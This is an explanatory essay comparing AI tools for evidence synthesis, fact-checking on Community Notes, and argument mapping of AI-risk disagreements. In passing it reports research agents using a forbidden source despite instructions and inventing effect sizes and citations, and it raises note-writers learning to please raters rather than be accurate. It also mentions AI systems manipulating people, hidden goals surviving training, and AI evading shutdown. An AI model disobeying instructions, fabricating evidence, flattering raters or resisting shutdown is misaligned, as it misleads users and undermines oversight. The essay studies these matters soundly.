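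The figures are impressive, but two people checked the system's output before it went into the final statistics, so the test doesn't show that otto-SR can work alone. Some of the extra studies may also be newer than the original reviews. Experienced Cochrane authors might do better than the graduate-level researchers did.

Other tests of screening give mixed results. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* reports that a method for updating an existing review caught every study the reviewers finally included and saved about 80% of the screening work. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, language models caught 82–93% of the relevant studies on two liver-disease topics. Garrison and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and a specialised program rank abstracts for several Cochrane reviews. Some studies that belonged in the reviews ranked low, and the team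 concluded that people still have to read every abstract. Part of the disagreement is about how many missed studies a reviewer can accept, which may be none in a field with only two trials.

### Tools are worse at drawing conclusions

The liver-disease study found that the models did well at screening but wrote poor reviews. A much larger test suggests the same. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) turned Cochrane reviews into questions and asked AI systems to search the web and write a one-paragraph conclusion for each. They used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

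A scoring program splits each paragraph into single facts and compares them with the Cochrane review:

- precision = share of the tool's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)
- recall = share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the tool's paragraph covers
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a paragraph contains 30 facts, of which the review supports 18, contradicts 3 and doesn't mention 9, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it also covers 4 of the 10 facts in the review's conclusion, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.46.

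The systems often found the Cochrane review itself online, even after the researchers told them not to use it, so Jung and colleagues ran the test again with those pages blocked. The table shows some of the results, with the cost of the blocked version.

| System | F1, review available | F1, review blocked | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 0.508 | 0.337 | $0.78 |
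| OpenAI o4-mini-deep-research | 0.427 | 0.315 | $0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 | $0.91 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 | $0.13 |
| DR Tulu | 0.175 | 0.145 | $0.003 |

Most of these systems date from 2025, and scores are rising. A newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, reached 0.411 with the reviews blocked, which is still below the invented paragraph's 0.46.

Better search alone probably won't fix this. The researchers read 20 logs of the agents' work and found synthesis failures in 18, but failures of search or source selection in only 6. Some agents treated "very uncertain" evidence as firm, and some made up effect sizes. Models also often reported a treatment's effect in the wrong direction.

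The scoring is harsh in some ways, since a true statement counts against the tool if the review's public summary doesn't mention it. Two doctors who labelled a sample of facts for precision agreed on only 69% of them. No human expert attempted the questions under the same conditions, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The contradictions are harder to excuse. Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of the paragraphs contained at least one fact that the Cochrane review contradicted. OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians, contradicted the review at least once in 51% of its answers, even though it had the review available.

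The difference in tasks helps explain the gap between these results and otto-SR's. Otto-SR applies fixed criteria one study at a time, and people check its work before anyone draws a conclusion. The systems in the other test had to do everything on their own, including judging how certain the evidence was.

Citations don't protect readers as well as they seem to. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. It also cites an earlier benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) finds that links from 14 models usually work and lead to relevant pages, but the pages often don't support the claims. Accuracy fell when the models searched more. So a reader who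 clicks a link and sees a relevant page may trust the claim too easily.

### Forty-eight tools for one trial

When Cochrane invited developers to enter AI tools for a trial in late 2025, it received 48 submissions. Cochrane chose two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and put five more on a reserve list. Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, show nine entrants' scores for following guidelines on responsible AI use. Eight of them, including otto-SR and Elicit, scored between 6 and 8 out of 10, so the field looks close, at least on that measure.

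OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all sell deep research products, and they compete for the same users as specialist firms such as Elicit and Consensus, which answer questions from scientific papers. By its own figures, Elicit can extract data from up to 40,000 papers per review and is 96% accurate on some kinds of data. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed DR Tulu, the open system in the table above. It costs very little to run but had the lowest score in the main comparison.

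People already use these tools heavily. Jung and colleagues cite OpenEvidence's own count of more than 200 million health consultations. In November 2026, two AI companies published studies of scientists' AI use within a day of each other. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Both studies cover only samples, so total use is larger.

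Philanthropic funding is small by comparison. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds open-source research assistants for literature review and other tasks, awards $4.5–5.5 million a year in total, typically in grants of $10,000 to $300,000. A grant for a forty-ninth general review tool would probably make good synthesis available only slightly sooner.

### What the market still undersupplies

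Many policy and strategy questions have no trials to combine. An official who wants to know whether licensing AI developers would reduce accidents has to draw on history, economic theory and case studies from other industries. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose et al., 2026) gives a rough idea of how tools perform on material less uniform than trials. In the study, language models extracted information from 536 papers on simulations of how diseases spread. GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers about 82% of the time overall, but accuracy on individual items ranged from 32% to 100%. The models did worse on complex or subjective items, which are likely to be common in policy questions.

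They also lack an equivalent of Cochrane's 9,000 or so reviews to test tools against. Some publicly minded projects are moving in this direction, including DESTINY and METIUS, which build shared tools for rapid synthesis in climate, health and the social sciences. James Thomas, who co-directs a research centre on evidence and policy, works on both.

Judging the quality of sources is a second gap. Otto-SR's ratings of bias agreed very closely with the human reference ratings for randomised trials (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74). It had an established checklist to follow in both cases, but there is no such checklist for a think-tank report or a company's announcement about its own product. A tool that treats these sources like careful studies will produce a confident and misleading summary. Even published trials can turn out to be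 unreliable after a review has included them.

Keeping a synthesis current seems technically feasible, given the 80% saving in screening and otto-SR's two-day update, but there is often no one to pay for it year after year. Jung and colleagues cite research finding that most Cochrane conclusions stay stable over time, so updates may matter less in medicine than one would expect. Updates probably matter far more on a subject like AI, where a summary of what models can do may be wrong within months.

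There is also little independent testing, even though the market is crowded. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews and guidelines, in which 89% had used an automation tool but many had stopped using one. The main obstacle to using the tools was not knowing how well they performed. Cochrane's CESAR trial is meant to measure this. It borrows a design from drug research in which several treatments share one control group, so the team can add a new tool or drop a weak one without starting again. Cochrane expected results in late 2026, and the Wellcome Trust, a charitable foundation, paid part of the cost.

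### Is faster reading what people need?

Finnveden doubts that narrowly structured reviews deserve priority. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, he calls a tool for "automatically finding and combining randomized trials of medical interventions" not ambitious enough. He thinks even perfect automation of that task might not speed up strategic work much. He prefers tools that help with open-ended problems such as policy analysis or working out how a threat might unfold.

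Finnveden's objection depends on what the tools are for. A health funder could reasonably reply that better treatment guidelines are valuable in themselves. For someone concerned mainly with decisions about AI, he seems right about tools like otto-SR. But his argument isn't a reason to neglect synthesis of messy policy evidence, which is close to what he asks for, though such work is much harder to score.

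A different doubt is that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck may move to later ones, such as experiments and validation. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) conclude that it does. For *AI in Science*, they combined data on the use of Google's Gemini with a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But they also reported spending substantial time checking AI output, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). These are the scientists' own estimates. Most of the team work for Google, which sells the tools, but that gives them little reason to exaggerate the time spent checking.

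If checking is now the bottleneck, a tool that only produces more summaries adds to the backlog of unchecked work. The doctors who labelled facts for Jung and colleagues needed about six minutes for each one, so checking every fact in a 30-fact paragraph would take about three hours. The scoring program needed about two seconds per fact and agreed with the doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. But it compared the facts with a finished Cochrane review, which someone asking a new question wouldn't have.

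## The case for fact-checking and claim verification first

The doctors in Jung and colleagues' study spent six minutes checking a claim. Hardly anyone who sees a doubtful claim online will do that, and the person who made the claim probably knows it. People who want to accelerate fact-checking tools first hope to make checking take so little effort that anyone who reads a claim can also see whether it holds up.

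### Why cheap checking might make honesty pay

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) suggests that most of the benefit would come from changing what people say, more than from helping individual readers. It argues that a society can settle into a pattern of high or low honesty, as it can with corruption. When most public statements are honest, people frown on lies and investigate suspicious claims, so they usually do better by being honest. Lying spreads further once it is common, because it no longer shocks anyone and liars face few consequences. Making claims easier to check could push a society towards the honest pattern.

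Suppose, using invented numbers, that a politician gains 10 points of support from a false claim and loses 40 if someone exposes it. If journalists have time to expose one false claim in ten, the politician loses 4 points on average and still comes out 6 ahead. If software exposes half of them, the average loss is 20 points, which is more than the politician gains. But where voters expect politicians to lie, exposure might reduce support by only 5 points, and the politician would benefit from lying even if every lie came out. Easier checking therefore discourages lying only if enough people care about the results.

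Forethought thinks honest societies are also safer, because unscrupulous people find it harder to gain power by manipulating opinion, and the public can see more easily who is taking catastrophic risks.

80,000 Hours hopes that AI fact-checkers will be more reliable and impartial than human ones, which could help with political disputes that are really about facts. Fact-checkers are also safer to build than planning or persuasion tools, and they may be safer than forecasting systems. 80,000 Hours worries that work on forecasting could make AI systems better at planning, and it regards very capable planners as a danger to human control. The safety argument seems right for plain checking, but a tool that learns to word its corrections so that readers accept them is closer to persuasion.

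### The tools Forethought sketches

The sketches include four tools for checking what people read. The costs are Forethought's own rough guesses from December 2025.

| Tool | What a reader would see | Rough cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on any content | A short card beside a misleading claim | 1–10 cents per post | Winning users and trust |
| Reliability tracking | A rating of someone's past facts, predictions and promises | Cents to hundreds of dollars per person | Vague claims, disputed subjects, lawsuits |
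| Rhetoric highlighting | Marks on loaded language, selective quotation and misused citations | At least $1 per hour of reading, perhaps hundreds | Cost |
| Provenance tracing | The chain of sources behind a claim, with a score for each link | No estimate | Most useful only at large scale |

Rhetoric highlighting is expensive because it examines every sentence. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour gets through about 600 sentences. With five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per call, an hour of reading uses 3 million tokens. The cost matters much less if thousands of readers share it, or if a writer runs the tool once before publishing.

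A reliability tracker would collect a person's public statements and check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against events, and promises against later actions. Pundits could improve their scores by saying only dull things or by deleting predictions that went wrong, so Forethought suggests giving credit for interesting claims and recording deletions.

Provenance tracing would expose circular sourcing, such as a newspaper citing a blog whose only source is that newspaper. Forethought also wants public tests of the AI systems themselves. One, a "flip test", changes only the company named in a question to see whether a model favours its own developer.

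All these tools do the most good if they reach many people, but most people won't go looking for them. Forethought suggests building them into websites and browsers that people already use, or aiming them at experts others rely on. For example, few people look at data from weather satellites, but everybody gets better forecasts because of it.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a mayor writes: "We doubled the police budget in 2024, and crime fell by a third." An automated checker would go through four steps:

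1. **Split the text into claims.** The sentence states that the budget doubled and that crime fell by a third. It also implies that the money caused the fall, and a checker that looks only at the literal words will miss this.
2. **Retrieve evidence.** The model writes search queries and reads what comes back, here the city's accounts and the police statistics. Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, found that models checked claims better when they had retrieved material to work from.
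3. **Judge each claim.** The evidence may support a claim, contradict it or be too thin to settle it. The system that Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran on the social network X declined to comment on 29% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and on another 6.9% for lack of evidence.
4. **Explain the verdict and cite sources.** Many tools do this badly. X users often ask Grok, the site's chatbot, whether a post is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found that only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

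Anyone can look up the mayor's budget figure, and the crime figure too, provided the police didn't change how they count crimes. But there is no such record for the implied claim about cause. If crime also fell by a third in cities that cut their police budgets, the mayor's sentence is misleading even though both stated facts are true.

In practice, corrections often address missing context. X lets note-writers select several reasons for correcting a post, and *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street, found that AI writers selected "missing important context" on 80% of their notes and "factual error" on 68%.

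People disagree about such cases too. Wack and Warren cite a test in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. An older version of Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often, 57.9% of the time. With so much disagreement among professionals, nobody can measure a tool's accuracy on such posts very precisely.

A clear ground truth doesn't guarantee correct answers, either. Election officials publish voting deadlines, so a chatbot could look them up. Before the US midterm elections, the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search products on voters' questions on behalf of a non-profit. McQue (2026) reports for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for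 example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the non-profit says it got comparable results on the web version.

These were general chatbots, and a dedicated checker that read only official pages should do better. The gap between the products is still a good argument for public testing, because a voter who asks one chatbot can't tell how often it gets such questions wrong.

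### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes on X is the main widely used fact-checking system open to AI writers. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if it wins support from people who usually disagree, a principle known as bridging. The programme began in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

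A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide everything. Community Notes instead fits a statistical model to all the ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term is higher for people who rate generously. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The program infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without data on anyone's politics. On X, these viewpoints correspond closely to left and right.

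The note term is the support for a note that raters' viewpoints can't explain. X displays a note if this term is high enough, with a basic threshold of about 0.4.

Imagine two notes, each with eight left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and two right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1). The overall mean is 0.5 and the rater terms are all zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | all say helpful (1) | all say helpful (1) |
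| Right-leaning raters | both say not helpful (0) | both say helpful (1) |
| Note viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prediction for the left | 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1 |
| Prediction for the right | 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1 |
| Displayed? | no | yes |

Note A would win an ordinary vote with 80% support. But the raters' viewpoints completely explain its ratings, so its note term is 0, and another fifty left-leaning supporters wouldn't raise it. The real program also pulls every term towards zero unless there are plenty of ratings, so a note that only a few people have rated scores low even if all of them liked it.

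Bridging measures agreement, which is only a rough guide to truth. An accurate note that embarrasses one side may never appear. The notes that do appear seem fairly reliable, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) cites a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about the vaccines entirely accurate.

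Coverage is a bigger weakness. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in early 2026, and only 3.3% had a displayed note. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% of the posts true, so people were doubting accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Community Notes can't help when a doubted post is accurate, because its rules don't allow X to display a note that says so. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on these posts anyway. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants honesty to be rewarded, because the system doesn't help honest people who are wrongly doubted.

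### AI systems as note-writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both AI systems and people write notes, but that only people rate them. X admitted its first AI writer on those terms in September 2025. Three studies have since compared how many notes raters found helpful enough for X to display, including *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* by De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026).

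| Study | Period | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street, all notes | September 2025 – March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues, all notes | February – May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, one AI writer, same set of posts | November 2025 – January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The studies of all notes may overstate how well AI writers do compared with human writers. The AI writers choose among posts that users have already marked as doubtful, and X lets them submit more notes if their earlier ones did well. An AI writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Human writers can choose any post, including ones that few raters will see.

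Li and Bakker avoided much of this problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts, but the timing put their AI writer at a disadvantage. It had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it, so two-thirds of the human notes on these posts came first and had longer to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all viewed the AI notes more favourably on average, though the difference was smallest on the right.

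A good AI writer is probably at least as good as the average volunteer. Its advantage was clearest on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and it had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Raters marked its notes as unnecessary more often than human notes (37% versus 26%), often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

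AI writers now supply a large share of the Community Notes that X displays. The biggest is the Community Writer, run by the Community Notes team. It predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note, uses two models to research and draft one, discards weak drafts, and deletes submitted notes whose first ratings are poor. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that raters found helpful. The number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86% since X began allowing AI writers. That figure comes from the team that built the system, but X publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can check it.

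The growth depends on very few writers. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes in early May 2026, and the topics and languages they cover reflect how their operators set them up. Relying heavily on a few checkers makes it more important that they are trustworthy. The Community Writer also learns from what raters liked, so it could become better at pleasing them without becoming more accurate.

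More AI drafts won't solve the shortage of human raters. R Street found that most notes never get enough ratings for a decision. Among notes that got a decision, the median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes, so quick drafting barely shortened the delay. X has also tried having Grok revise its drafts in response to volunteers' suggestions. De and colleagues found that the revisions improved the notes, but half of the revised notes had five raters or fewer, and X displayed only 1.8% of them.

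Forethought suggests having a program predict how readers will react to a note, so that a promising one can appear at once. Real ratings would then confirm or remove it. Showing notes early would help with fast-moving rumours, but nobody would have approved the note during its first few hours online.

X already pays for its own AI note writer and has published the code, so another one would probably add little. Outside funders and developers could do more by extending notes to other websites, attracting raters, or finding a way to confirm true claims.

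### Do the checks help readers?

An accurate check can still mislead people if they misread it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024) tested this with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw each headline with a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a later analysis of the data, reports that the model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. But it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false, so it confirmed only 15% of them.

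On average, the AI checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. They also lowered belief in true headlines that the model wrongly labeled false, and raised belief in false headlines that it marked as unsure. DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT tested is now outdated. Newer models with web search should make fewer of these mistakes, but an "unsure" verdict may well confuse readers just as much today.

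Later studies also suggest that people follow the AI's verdict, which helps only when the verdict is right. In the *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) experiment, accuracy labels from ChatGPT changed which headlines people believed and wanted to share. The effect was stronger for headlines that suited their politics, so labels may be least effective where readers most need correcting.

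Help from an AI may also leave people no better at judging news for themselves. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for four weeks as they discussed news headlines and images with a chatbot. Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, reports that participants were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news with the chatbot's help. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the paper on the study, found no lasting gain in skill, and MIT News compares the effect to the way GPS has weakened people's sense of direction. The sample is small, and the result matters less if the tool is always available, as it would be if notes appeared automatically beside the text.

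Partial coverage can also mislead readers. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warning labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. If readers of X react the same way, notes on a few posts may make all the false posts without notes seem somewhat more credible.

Notes seem to slow the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced spread by 62% on average. The second study also found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. The deletions give some support to Forethought's idea that people dislike being caught, but its argument needs evidence that people make fewer misleading claims once they expect someone to check them. A reliability tracker could help provide that evidence by keeping a dated record of what each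 person said before and after their first correction.

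## The case for argument mapping and finding the points of disagreement first

A fact-checker needs a record to check against, and a forecasting system needs events that happen soon enough to score. Some of the most important questions about AI have neither. For example, nobody can look up whether a system that behaves well in testing will still behave well once it is more capable than its testers, and events may settle the question too late for the answer to be useful. Until then, people making decisions can only examine the reasons on each side. People who want to accelerate argument mapping first think that reasoning others can inspect is what is most lacking on such questions, and that AI could help produce it with much less work.

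Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, gives a reason to expect the shortage to get worse. Developers can train a model intensively wherever a program can check its answers, so AI is improving quickly in mathematics and programming. Dai says it has helped far less with philosophy, long-range strategy or even economics, where feedback is slow or disputed. Dai can't trust a model to judge whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field are reasonable, and sees hardly any improvement on this. Dai thinks manipulating people also gets fast feedback, since a developer soon learns whether users liked an answer. If that is right, AI may get better at producing plausible arguments before it gets better at telling which ones are sound.

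One reply is that general reasoning is improving too. On this view, models lag mainly in metacognition, the ability to notice and correct flaws in one's own thinking, and researchers have several ways to work on it. Both sides could be right, because models can get better at reasoning about strategy while that skill still falls further behind their programming. But the reply weakens the case for special effort, because if the next few models will reason well about strategy anyway, a mapping tool built this year brings the benefits forward by less time.

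### What an argument map contains

An argument map is a diagram of the reasons for and against a conclusion. Take an invented example: "The company should delay its new model, because outside testers broke its safeguards within a day." A full map would contain:

- Stated claims: the conclusion (the company should delay) and the premise (testers broke the safeguards).
- Unstated claims: the argument also assumes that the company would use the delay to fix the safeguards.
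- Support links: arrows from the premises to the conclusion. These two premises only work together, so the map joins them before they reach the conclusion.
- Attack links: "The testers had an old version" disputes a premise. "Equally capable models are already on sale" accepts the premises but disputes the step from them to the conclusion, which philosophers call an undercut.
- Evidence: the testers' report, for instance.
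- Confidence: a reader might be 90% sure that the testers broke the safeguards and 40% sure that the company would fix them. If the two are independent, there is only a 36% chance that both premises hold.

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha et al., 2026) describes a program that draws most of an argument map automatically. A language model lists the claims in a text, picks out the main conclusion and works out which other claims support or attack it. It then does the same for each of those claims until none are left, and looks for missing premises. The maps don't record how confident anyone is in the claims, which a tool needs in order to find a crux.

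### How to find a crux

A crux is a claim in a disagreement that, if settled, would change someone's conclusion. In an invented example, Ann puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20% and Ben puts it at 2%. For each sub-claim on their argument map, both say how likely it is and what their risk estimate would become if it proved true or false.

| Sub-claim | Ann: chance it's true | Ann's risk estimate if true / if false | Ben: chance it's true | Ben's risk estimate if true / if false | Expected gap, by Ann's odds / by Ben's odds |
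|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training will leave hidden goals in advanced AI | 60% | 32% / 2% | 5% | 21% / 1% | 7 / 1.5 |
| AI will do most office work by 2035 | 80% | 22% / 12% | 60% | 2.4% / 1.4% | 17.8 / 16 |
| An accident caused by AI will kill 100 people by 2030 | 10% | 56% / 16% | 10% | 11% / 1% | 18 / 18 |

Each person's answers have to fit their overall estimate. For Ann and the first sub-claim, 0.6 × 32% + 0.4 × 2% = 20%.

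If hidden goals survive training, the gap shrinks to 11 points (32 − 21), and if they don't, it shrinks to 1. The average remaining gap is 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 1 = 7 points by Ann's odds and 1.5 by Ben's. Either way, settling this claim would close most of the gap, so it is the crux. By contrast, Ann and Ben could argue about office work for months and end up almost as far apart as they began.

The accident would alarm both of them, but they already agree on how likely it is. The gap between them would widen to 45 points if it happened and narrow to 15 if it didn't. Weighted by those agreed odds, the average is 18, the same as their current gap. If two people agree on the odds of a sub-claim, and the same person would stay more worried whatever the answer, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, therefore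 uses two measures. The "value of information" is how far an answer would move one person, and the "value of discrimination" is how far it would change the gap between two people.

Nobody knows how to settle Ann and Ben's crux soon, so their next step would be to look for an experiment or an early sign that bears on it.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute ran their project in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Of the 22 participants, 11 were worried about AI and the other 11, including nine superforecasters, were sceptics. The median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%.

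For eight weeks the participants read, debated on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views before proposing cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants then made forecasts on the most promising ones, much as Ann and Ben did.

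One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The discussions themselves didn't narrow the gap much either. By the end, the worried group's median estimate had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were responding more to AI.

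These results are disappointing for anyone who hopes a good map will produce agreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the results. Part of the explanation is that the cruxes had to resolve by 2030, while much of the disagreement was about later events. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%. The groups also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, and a clearer diagram of such an argument won't persuade someone who distrusts all of them.

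The project found that neither AI's near-term economic effects nor progress in many of its capabilities was a strong crux, although people argue about both constantly. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. A funder could use these findings to choose between experiments, even if the participants never agree.

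AI might reduce the work such projects take. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes two camps of scientists who disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted the competing claims, which helped identify the central disagreements, and drafted experiments. The scientists refined the designs and ran two of them, after which the camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged. There was no comparison group without AI, so the experiments may have contributed more to the convergence than the AI did. This dispute also had a decisive test available, unlike the dispute about AI risk. Even among scientists, convergence isn't the norm. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects reported that beliefs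 had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

### Can language models draw the maps?

Automated argument mapping systems do well on short, tidy arguments. Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 textbook arguments, averaging about 330 characters each. It found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. Among arguments where the system's map and the book's shared at least two claims, about 81% of the links it drew matched the book's.

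The system did badly on longer texts. On persuasive essays by students, it scored 0.4 out of 100 for finding the links between claims, compared with 56 for an older, specialised program. The scoring was strict, because a claim counted only if the system marked exactly the same words as the human annotators. When the researchers supplied the claims, the score rose to 23, which is still poor. Repeated runs on the same text could also produce quite different maps, and someone who sees only one could easily mistake it for the definitive structure of the argument.

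Classifying one argument at a time is easier. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if an argument was for or against a thesis. GPT-5.2 was right 91.9% of the time on material from debate websites, and 78.0% on a harder set that included sentences making no argument. Models often missed implied criticism. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) used 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament, labelled by three people with expertise in EU politics. Large reasoning models with no special training classified the pairs better than smaller models trained for this kind of task.

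Models are weaker at telling good arguments from bad ones than at picking out the parts of an argument. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 46 tasks. The best, GPT-4.1, scored 0.60 out of 1 for picking out parts but only 0.48 for judging quality. GPT-4.1 is well behind today's models, so both scores are probably out of date. But larger models had less of an advantage in judging quality than in most other skills, which fits Dai's complaint.

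In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) came closest to an automatic crux-finder. They used models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The arguments for 76% of the conclusions had unstated premises, so a tool that maps only what people say would miss a lot. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, which wouldn't disappear if some other disagreement were resolved.

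One comparison paired Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run. One root disagreement was whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four other disagreements followed from it. Across the existential-risk debate, about 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values.

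Koçak and colleagues point out that the Forecasting Research Institute's project took months to reach a similar conclusion. The agreement is encouraging, and software can read hundreds of interviews without taking up the speakers' time. But Koçak and colleagues used a language model to identify the root disagreements by predicting what would happen if they were resolved. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the people themselves, which is slower but gives much better evidence about what would change their minds.

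### Does AI debate help people judge claims?

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes experiments to find which arguments and which ways of breaking down a question lead people to the truth in areas that are hard to check. He also likes Tom Davidson's idea of training AI systems to manipulate people in a study, seeing which techniques they use, and teaching people to spot those techniques.

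He thinks some of this work is urgent because studies of how AI advice affects human forecasts have to wait for events to happen. A model trained only on old text can be tested on past events at any time, but people can't forget what they know. He also expects technical and political questions to give different results. An argument format that helps someone find a backdoor in a program may not help them judge an American deal with China over AI.

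Experiments on AI debate are a good start on this programme. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person who doesn't know the answer decides which is right. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, an answer that is wrong about half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead used little-known scientific and technological developments. Their five experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic.

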